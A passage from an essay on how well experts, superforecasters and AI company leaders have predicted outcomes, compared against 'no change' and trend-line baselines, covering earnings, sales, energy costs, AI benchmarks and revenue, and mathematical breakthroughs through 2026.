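| Months before the announcement | Analysts' lead | Analysts' median error | Median error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.82% | – | – |
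| 11 | 0.35% | 0.30% too high | 0.52% too low |
| 23 | −0.14% | 1.04% too high | 0.82% too low |
| 35 | −0.41% | 1.73% too high | 1.08% too low |

The analysts' average error 11 months ahead was about 3% of the share price for established companies, so a lead of 0.35% was useful but small. The median errors show that "no change" forecasts were too low, because earnings tend to grow, while analysts' forecasts were too high, and more so the further ahead they looked.

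The comparisons at 11, 23 and 35 months are the most informative about judgement, because the company has just published the annual earnings that the "no change" forecast repeats. Analysts have no newer accounts, so any lead must come from better interpretation or other kinds of information. In the month of the announcement, by contrast, they have usually seen three of the four quarters of the year being forecast, while "no change" still repeats the previous year's earnings. When Bradshaw and colleagues updated the baseline every quarter, the analysts' largest lead at any range fell from 2.82% to 0.62%. Most of the analysts' apparent insight therefore came from newer published accounts, which a model could also have used.

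Analysts' forecasts of large changes in earnings beat a forecast of "no change" shortly before the announcement but lost to it long before. One month before the announcement, the third of forecasts that predicted the largest changes were more accurate than "no change" by 5.7% of the share price, compared with 0.44% for the third that predicted the smallest. At 35 months, the boldest forecasts were less accurate than "no change" by 0.69% of the share price, while the most cautious were still more accurate by about 0.2%. An analyst who has seen most of the year's results usually has a good reason to predict a large change, but predicting one three years ahead mostly added error.

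The three-year figures are partly unfair to the analysts. Few of them published forecasts that far ahead, so Bradshaw and colleagues usually constructed the forecast by applying the analysts' long-term growth rate to their two-year forecast. Where analysts published an explicit three-year forecast, they kept a lead of 0.20% at 35 months.

The 2012 version of the paper also tested a naive extrapolation of the analysts' forecast for the coming year. For earnings two and three years ahead, this was more accurate than both "no change" and the analysts' own longer-range forecasts. Apparently, the analysts' knowledge of the coming year was useful for longer forecasts too, but adding their views about later years made those forecasts less accurate.

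The analysts also had help that most forecasters, such as those predicting interest rates, lack. Managers can guide analysts towards the likely result and have some discretion over the earnings they report. Staff at an AI company have a similar advantage when they forecast its next release, since the company chooses what to release and when.

### When managers overrule the software

In the earnings studies, people and models made separate forecasts. In many businesses, software makes the first forecast and a manager then decides whether to change it, which is closer to what Cotra did with METR's trend line. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts and outcomes from four companies and found that managers' changes helped on average at three of them. Larger changes tended to bring larger improvements,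 while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward changes were much less likely to improve the forecast than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

An earlier working paper on the same study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, includes the errors before and after each kind of change. Three of the companies were manufacturers that made monthly forecasts, and the fourth was a retailer that made weekly ones. The errors are percentages of actual sales:

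| | Mean error: software → final | Median error: software → final | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 29% → 40% | 20% → 18% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 47% → 27% | 21% → 16% | 28% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 32% → 65% | 21% → 43% | 51% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 41% → 29% | 25% → 21% | 21% |

When the manufacturers raised forecasts, the median error fell a little, but some very large overestimates pushed up the mean. Percentage errors also exaggerate the harm from these changes, because a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100% of actual sales, while one that is too high can be wrong by any amount. At the retailer, both the median and mean errors got much worse. When its managers raised a forecast, that was the wrong direction about half the time, which is no better than chance.

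At the manufacturers, a third of the changes managers made straight after a wrong-way change were also in the wrong direction, and for upward changes the figure was 43%. Such repeats should have been rare if the managers had only got the timing wrong, for example because a promotion boosted sales a month later than expected.

Small changes failed instead because managers often moved the forecast in the wrong direction. A change in the right direction improves a forecast as long as it is less than twice the size needed, so small changes are rarely too large to help. At the manufacturers, managers got the direction right for 55% of smaller-than-typical increases, compared with 74% of larger ones. Fildes and colleagues treat the size of a change as a sign of how reliable the manager thought the information was. This seems reasonable, though they could not observe the information itself.

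Managers at the manufacturers changed 61% to 92% of forecasts, depending on the company, but there cannot have been exceptional news about most of their products every month. In laboratory experiments, people also adjust statistical forecasts when they have no extra information, apparently because they see patterns in random variation. Some continued even when a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

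The choice of baseline matters here too. The retailer's managers improved the software's forecasts when they lowered them, but a forecast that repeated the latest sales would have had a mean error about 4 percentage points smaller than their adjusted forecasts had. The managers were correcting a poor model, and replacing it would have taken less work.

### Forecasting the cost of energy technologies

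The falling cost of solar panels and wind power is a closer comparison to AI progress than earnings or weekly sales are, because it also involves a technology that improves over decades and experts who know what is happening in the laboratories. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. Some forecasts came from expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists, by interview or survey, for a best estimate and a range of possible costs. The rest came from models that Meng and colleagues fitted only to data from before the forecast date.

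The models relied on two simple regularities. Under Moore's law, in the general form used here, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. If that percentage is 20%, three doublings reduce the cost to 0.8³, or 51%, of its starting level. Neither law includes any information about how solar panels or wind turbines work.

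The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges contained the actual costs much more often. The experts must have known about designs and manufacturing plans that the cost data did not yet reflect, but this knowledge was not enough to make their forecasts as accurate as the models'.

But both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies, predicting costs that were too high. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason was structural change across the energy sector, driven by government policies and by social and market forces. Averaging the experts' forecasts with the models' would not have corrected this shared error. Averaging might have helped with company earnings, where analysts' forecasts were too high and "no change" forecasts were too low. The result also shows that experts are not always too optimistic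 about their own subject. The superforecasters who expected spending on AI training to slow sharply were similarly cautious.

### When can people trust their intuition?

Experts' intuition is excellent in some occupations and poor in others. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, tries to explain why. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds without comparing options. They found that they largely agreed. Intuition is a form of recognition, in which people notice cues that they have learned to associate with certain outcomes. They can learn those associations only if their environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and they have enough opportunity to learn them.

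The first condition is a regular environment, where cues reliably indicate what will happen next. The second is enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn what the cues mean. Fire commanders and experienced nurses usually have both. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not, though they may feel just as confident. Kahneman and Klein therefore warn against treating an expert's confidence as evidence of accuracy.

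Weather forecasters need both feedback and reliable cues to predict well. They make explicit predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right, and Gardner and Tetlock describe them as one of the best-calibrated professional groups ever studied. Yet Gardner and Tetlock say that forecasts more than about a week ahead are no better than flipping a coin, because feedback cannot help when there are no cues to learn from.

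Whether AI forecasting meets both conditions depends on the question. Predicting next quarter's score on an established benchmark comes fairly close, because scores often follow a steady trend for a while and the result arrives within months. Someone who forecasts 20 benchmarks every quarter gets 80 results a year, but one strong new model may raise all 20 scores at once, so the forecaster learns less than they would from 80 independent results. The feedback can also be unclear. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, for instance, was too uncertain for most forecasters to learn much about how good their guess was. A regular environment also helps trend extrapolation at least as much as it helps human judgement, so a forecaster would probably need extra information to beat the trend, such as having tried the next model.

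Good intuition about how useful AI will be at work next year is harder to develop. People who use AI every day quickly learn whether the current model can do a particular task. A programmer, for example, may know within minutes whether the code runs. But Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals can be skilled at one part of their work and unskilled at another without noticing the difference. Someone who knows what today's model can do may therefore be bad at predicting how next year's model will affect a whole company. Nobody can check that prediction for a year, and even then people may disagree about the result, as they do about the gap between public benchmarks and OpenAI's internal figures. Usefulness also depends on prices, habits and company rules, which may not change at the same rate as the models.

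Forecasting the date of human-level AI meets neither condition. Nobody has seen such an AI arrive, so nobody has been able to learn which signs precede it, and forecasters will find out only once whether they were right. They can practise on intermediate milestones, but a good record on those would not show that they knew how many milestones remained. A researcher's strong feeling that the date is near, or far away, is therefore weak evidence, however much they know about AI.

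The evidence against clinical judgement is a good reason to be sceptical of people's intuitive dates for human-level AI, but not to trust a model's date instead. Kahneman and Klein explain that formulas tend to beat people in irregular environments because they can detect weak cues and apply them consistently. But someone first has to find those cues in a large number of past cases, as was done with patients and prisoners for Meehl's formulas. There are no past cases of human-level AI, so anyone who fits a curve to current data still has to decide what level on the curve would count as human-level AI.

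### New facts and new weights

In most of these cases, judgement improved a forecast when the forecaster had a relevant fact that the model lacked. Analysts who had seen a company's results for three quarters of the year could easily beat a forecast that ignored them. Managers who made large changes to a sales forecast, presumably because they had heard something important, usually moved it in the right direction. When people had the same facts as the model and just weighted them differently, they tended to lose accuracy. This happened to clinicians working from patients' files, and probably to managers when they made their many small changes.

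A new fact helps a forecaster only if it makes a real difference to the outcome and the forecaster can judge roughly how large that difference will be. Clinicians learned new things in interviews and still did no better than the formulas. The retailer's managers knew about promotions, but they raised forecasts too much, and often raised them when they should not have. The energy experts are the hardest case to explain, because they had plenty of relevant knowledge and still lost to two simple rules. They may have known much more about particular designs than about how fast the whole industry would grow.

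The advantage also fades with time. Once Bradshaw and colleagues added the latest quarterly results to the baseline, most of the analysts' lead disappeared, and what the analysts knew about the coming year did not make them good at forecasting the third year. Cotra's small adjustment to METR's trend line in January 2026 mostly reweighted published measurements, so there was little reason to expect it to improve the forecast. An Anthropic employee who had already worked with Opus 4.6 would have had new information, but it would have been much more useful for predicting METR's next estimate than for predicting the time horizon in 2029.

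## How have AI researchers and skilled forecasters done against simple trend lines?

Since 2021, AI researchers and superforecasters have usually predicted slower progress on AI tests than occurred. A trend line would not always have done better, because many of the tests were too new to have a trend. Older predictions were mostly dates for human-level AI, which could only be compared with each other.

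### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when AI would match human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. The predictions were often fifty years apart, but many put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, including 21 of the 62 that the study counted as expert and 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'.

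The comparison between experts and others was based on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala used a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the possible methods. As a result, some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, counted as experts in some rows and as non-experts in others. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

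Sorting people by what they actually worked on gives a different picture. The first two columns below come from Armstrong's new analysis, and the last from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same data:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
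| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differ, though the last column covers only 41 people. The clustering still appears in every group except the "others". But the differences may come more from who makes predictions than from what they know. People who think general AI is close are more likely to work on it, and people with striking views are more likely to publish them. AI Impacts found that people tend to give dates about a decade later in surveys than similar people do in public statements.

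Nobody could say in 2012 which group was right, because human-level AI had not arrived. The only predictions that had already failed were those that expected it too soon. The seven AI researchers in the cleaned dataset who made predictions before 2000 gave a median date of 1988. More recent errors have mostly been predictions that advances would come later than they did.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

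In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI progress on four benchmarks. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best AI score on each benchmark as of 30 June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a collection of competition problems on which the best AI then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%, almost as high as their forecast for June 2025.

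The forecasts for the other three benchmarks were closer:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (images altered to fool the AI) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The contest may be partly to blame, because the prizes came to only about $20 per person for each question and Hypermind's interface limited how wide an interval people could give. But Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast without those limits. The team gave only about a one-in-four chance that the record would exceed 50.3% even by 2026.

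The MATH result came from one model, Minerva, which Google published on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been slightly too high, and people might have taken the contest as evidence that forecasters were good at predicting AI.

A trend line would not have solved this problem. Before Minerva there was hardly any trend to extend, and a forecast of "no change" would have been much too low, even further from the result than the forecasters were. After Minerva, a straight line through 6.9% and 50.3% would have reached 100% around June 2023, far above the actual record of 69.6% that Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in*.

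Steinhardt made his own forecast for that second year, and both results fell near the middle of what he expected, with MATH at the 41st percentile of his distribution and MMLU at the 66th. He had looked at the overall trend but had also listed specific ways AI might get better at mathematics, which he could easily imagine adding 14 percentage points. The gain was 18 points. Most of the improvements he listed happened, although he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

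Steinhardt ranked several groups of forecasters, with himself and the Metaculus crowd about level at the top, followed by the AI experts in a 2022 tournament, the superforecasters in the same tournament, and the Hypermind forecasters. The ranking is rough because it covers only two benchmarks and the tournament asked about 2024 instead of 2023. Steinhardt therefore placed the tournament's participants by judging how plausible their forecasts looked next to Metaculus's more recent ones.

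In the first year, Steinhardt thought that AI researchers were even more pessimistic than the forecasters. Sarma and colleagues describe the change as an improvement in the researchers' calibration. But the earlier impression came mostly from hallway conversations, while the later one came from different people who had written down probabilities with some money at stake. Steinhardt suspects that the effort put into these forecasts explains part of the difference, and that researchers who agree to enter a forecast are also more likely to be right.

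### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

That 2022 tournament is the largest test so far of experts against superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October, and 169 people worked through four stages, partly in teams. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy.

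The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
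| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts were clearly less surprised than the superforecasters, but they were surprised too. On the Olympiad question, the experts gave a gold medal an 8.6% chance, nearly four times the superforecasters' 2.3%. Brier scores show little of that difference. The experts scored 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%.

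The experts' figures come from few people. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, notes that the tournament had a small sample of AI specialists, and only five of them answered one of its main questions about advanced AI and nine answered another. At least one well-informed person also skipped the MMLU question. This participant in both contests wrote under Steinhardt's post that they did so because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public.

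Some of the superforecasters' error came from missing public news. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile forecast for the MATH record in 2024 was 55%, even though Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were answering. They later raised their forecasts. The AI experts' first forecasts were higher, perhaps only because they had already heard about Minerva. If so, they had a real advantage, but anyone could have matched it by reading the paper.

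### Were the specialists better informed or just more optimistic?

The climate questions make the AI experts' lead less impressive. Both groups expected green technology to advance much faster than it did, and the specialists expected more than the superforecasters:

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters | Climate experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
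| CO₂ that machines removed directly from the air, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

On carbon capture, the specialists' median forecast was 60 times too high and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. In both AI and climate, specialists predicted more progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate. The experts may have done better on the AI questions because they knew more about AI, or because they tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on. Not all specialists have this tendency, since the energy specialists whom Meng and colleagues studied expected costs to fall more slowly than they actually did.

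Across all the subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts for each question improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

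This comparison pools all the subjects, so it does not show that a trend line forecasts AI better than people do. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly, and simple rules are good at predicting both. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results does not give the trend rule's accuracy on the AI questions separately. The "no change" rule must have done badly on them, because it implied that benchmark scores would stay where they were and that AI would not win an Olympiad gold medal. The accuracy of trend extrapolation would depend on the trend chosen. For MATH, a forecaster would have to decide how to treat the jump from 7% to 50%, and for the Olympiad, there was no series of AI results to extend in 2022.

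Short-range accuracy did not show whose views about the distant future to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who expected AI to cause a catastrophe did about as well on the short-range questions as people who did not.

This is weak evidence that short-range skill is irrelevant to long-range questions. With 38 questions on many subjects and little difference in accuracy between groups, a modest link would have been hard to detect. But it does mean that the tournament's results so far support neither the worriers nor the sceptics. A better test will come in 2030, when more questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance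 and AI experts 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A group with a more optimistic view of AI did much better on benchmarks in 2025. Around the start of that year, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress. Most had found it through X or the organisation's newsletter. They were typically early in their careers, and half of them expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

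| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

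The median forecast beat "no change" on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the margin depends on the starting point. OpenAI's o3 model raised the record to 71.7% in the weeks around the survey. "No change" from that score would have missed by 9 points, while the median forecast missed by 7. On Cybench, the forecasters were 20 points too low. Based on some of their explanations, Epoch AI thinks many judged by how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

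These forecasters followed AI closely, and their success suggests that doing so helps. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

They were much less accurate about revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but starting from the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would still have left them far too low. Many of them extended what they took to be the trend and expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew nearly fivefold.

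In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger and more regular exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, a panellist, scored some of the panel's forecasts and his own in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most over the previous 18 months and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

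In August 2025 Todd predicted that the record on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The record was about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents, a group of newsletter readers, had correctly predicted 40% for the end of 2025 more than half a year before Todd made his forecast. Most of the panel therefore expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than the newsletter readers had expected for the end of 2025.

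The panel did no better on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, again well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but the record had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. The panel also underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Superforecasters expected it to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

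The clearest comparison with a trend line comes from METR's time horizon at 80% success. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covering a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, the median forecasts for the longest horizon by the end of 2026 were:

| Forecast | Horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours |
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
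| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| 1.5 hours in April, doubling every 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| 1.5 hours in April, doubling every 4.3 months | 5.8 hours |

The two calculated rows assume that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one. On that assumption, the experts' median exactly matches METR's long-run trend, and Todd's forecast of 6 hours is close to the trend since 2023. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model had nearly reached the experts' year-end figure with more than seven months to go. In October, Todd thought that 6 hours was still on track.

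So the experts matched one trend line and did worse than another. They may have considered METR's data and concluded that the faster growth since 2023 was temporary, in which case their judgement made their forecasts less accurate. They may instead have extended the best-known line without adding anything to it.

Their answer to a second question suggests that they did expect a slowdown. The median expert gave even odds that AI would reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only 1.2 doublings, so the two medians imply that the doubling time would lengthen from about 7 months to around three years. The superforecasters' date was 2028. They had been the more cautious group in 2022, but by spring 2026 they expected slightly faster progress than the experts on both questions.

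### Famous problems in mathematics

Forecasters did worst on whether AI could solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, such as the Millennium Prize Problems. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054.

In September 2026 AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers' median forecast, made less than two years earlier, was about 28 years too late.

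The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had been less pessimistic, partly because its question also counted AI that substantially helped to solve a problem. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, the last of which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) highlights. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely, and the most optimistic quarter put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the result, which he did in July 2025.

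A single miss on an event that forecasters called 10% likely is weak evidence of poor forecasting. The misses on MATH, the Olympiad and FrontierMath make it look worse, but the four misses are not independent. All of them involve mathematics, so anyone who underestimated how fast AI would learn mathematical reasoning would have got all four wrong.

There was no trend line to use instead. Todd had a curve for FrontierMath, but he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. No measurement could have settled that reasonable doubt in advance.

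Armstrong and Sotala made a similar distinction in 2012 between progress by "grind", which takes a lot of money and routine work, and progress by insight. People can often estimate how long grind will take, and Armstrong and Sotala saw Moore's law as the best example. But they thought insight was very hard to predict, and asked how anyone could estimate when mathematicians would settle the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture. AI's later advances in mathematics depended partly on grind, because companies spent heavily on training better models, and those models produced the insights. The leading experts in mathematics or AI research had no special way of knowing that this would work so soon.

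Long-range dates in AI Impacts' surveys had already proved unstable. The organisation ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT was released between the two. A date that can move so far in one year was not a reliable forecast, even if the new one is closer to the truth.

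### Why did forecasts run low?

One reason is that forecasters expected a period of fast progress to end. When Todd made his early forecasts in 2025, he could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would continue or revert to the older rate, so he often picked a number halfway between the two. Progress continued at the faster rate. The panel's experts seem to have expected a full return to the older rate, since their median forecast for the 80% time horizon matches the slower trend.

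In the 2022 tournament, some teams argued that impressive recent progress was a reason to expect advanced AI soon, and others replied that this gave the recent past too much weight. One participant called the 50.3% score on MATH "a warning to not underestimate future progress", but the superforecasters still underestimated it.

Expecting fast growth to slow down is often sensible. Bradshaw and colleagues found that when analysts predicted large changes in earnings three years ahead, their predictions were less accurate than a forecast of no change. AI forecasters may have followed a good general rule in a case where it failed. But they had only one long period of fast progress to learn from, so we can't tell from their record how often the rule would fail in future.

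People also misread percentage scores. Scores on a hard test usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. A rise from 2% to 4% can therefore reflect more progress than it seems to, and a rise from 40% to 60% less. Todd realised that he had been treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when it was closer to one from 10% to 20%.

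A simple way to extend an S-shaped curve is to convert each score *s* to odds, *s* / (1 − *s*). On a steady S-shaped trend, the odds grow by the same factor each year. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 40.7% in about a year, so the odds rose from 0.02 to 0.69, a factor of about 34. Another nine months at that rate would bring the odds to 9.6, or a score of 91%. A straight line through the same two points gives 70%. The record in September 2026 was 94%.

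The better curve's predictions still depend on the choice of starting point. OpenAI's o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath at the end of 2024. Starting the S-shaped curve there, instead of at the previous record of 2%, lowers the prediction for September 2026 from 91% to 55%. As with METR's time horizons, two people could follow the same rule and get predictions that differ by more than most forecasters' errors.

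Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. In total, the outcomes of three of his formal forecasts fell within his intervals, and the two forecasts that missed were much too low. He chose which forecasts to discuss and had followed AI closely throughout, so his record is weak evidence of how well a typical expert would do after making the same corrections. Correcting for past pessimism can also go too far. Todd's median forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now expects to be too high.

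Even forecasters known for expecting fast progress sometimes guessed too low. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The scenario's other claims overall predicted faster progress than occurred. Todd cites the forecasters' own later estimate that events had moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

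Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. They deserve some credit, because fast progress on benchmarks could have tempted them to predict a larger effect. But a forecast of "no change" would have given the same answer, so theirs added little information. Most of them forecast too low on benchmarks, where a good forecast could have told people something new.

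## How accurate have AI company leaders and former insiders been?

Leaders of AI companies have usually predicted faster progress than occurred, while most researchers and superforecasters predicted slower progress. Some of the events the leaders predicted happened within months of the deadline, and others still have not happened. Many forecasts are also worded in ways that let people dispute whether they came true.

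The field's founders also predicted progress too early, and by a wider margin. Herbert Simon, who co-wrote one of the first AI programs in the 1950s, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. Few people knew more about AI than Simon and Minsky, but writing the programs of the day gave them no practice at predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

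### Dated forecasts since 2023

Today's leaders have more evidence to work with, and some of them were right early about the general direction. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that when he worked at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, he and his colleagues had found that models improved predictably with more computing power and data. Those models cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, and the group expected the trend to continue up to $10 billion. Training costs have since risen at least 10,000-fold, and models have kept improving. These insiders extrapolated successfully at a time when many people doubted the trend, though Amodei was describing it in hindsight.

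Forecasts with deadlines are easier to check. In the table, Amodei's forecasts of March 2025 come from the same transcript, and those of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, come from his blog. Amodei's January forecast, made at Davos, comes from Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The rest are quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, a blog post that collects and grades forecasts. They include two by Elon Musk, who founded xAI, and one by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

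| Forecaster | Wording | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Disputed |
| Amodei, January 2025 | "AI systems that are broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 | Open |
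| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Missed across the industry; true at Anthropic by October 2025, according to Amodei |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing essentially all of the code" (he said this "may" happen) | March 2026 | Missed across the industry |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across a whole bunch of fields" | March 2027 to March 2029 | Open |
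| Anthropic, March 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
| Altman, June 2025 | "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Met by September 2026 |
| Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence: "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met, with weeks left |
| Suleyman, 2025 | AI that acts over "infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | Not met, with weeks left |
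| OpenAI, 2025 | "very small discoveries" in 2026 and "more significant discoveries" from 2028 | 2026 and 2028 | Both met by September 2026 |

The forecasts that clearly came true were about discoveries. Altman's phrase "novel insights" could cover almost anything, but solving the Navier–Stokes problem would count under even a strict reading. OpenAI expected significant discoveries from 2028, but its own AI solved a Millennium Prize problem more than a year before then. Although its staff could see unreleased models in 2025, the company publicly underestimated what its models would do in mathematics the following year.

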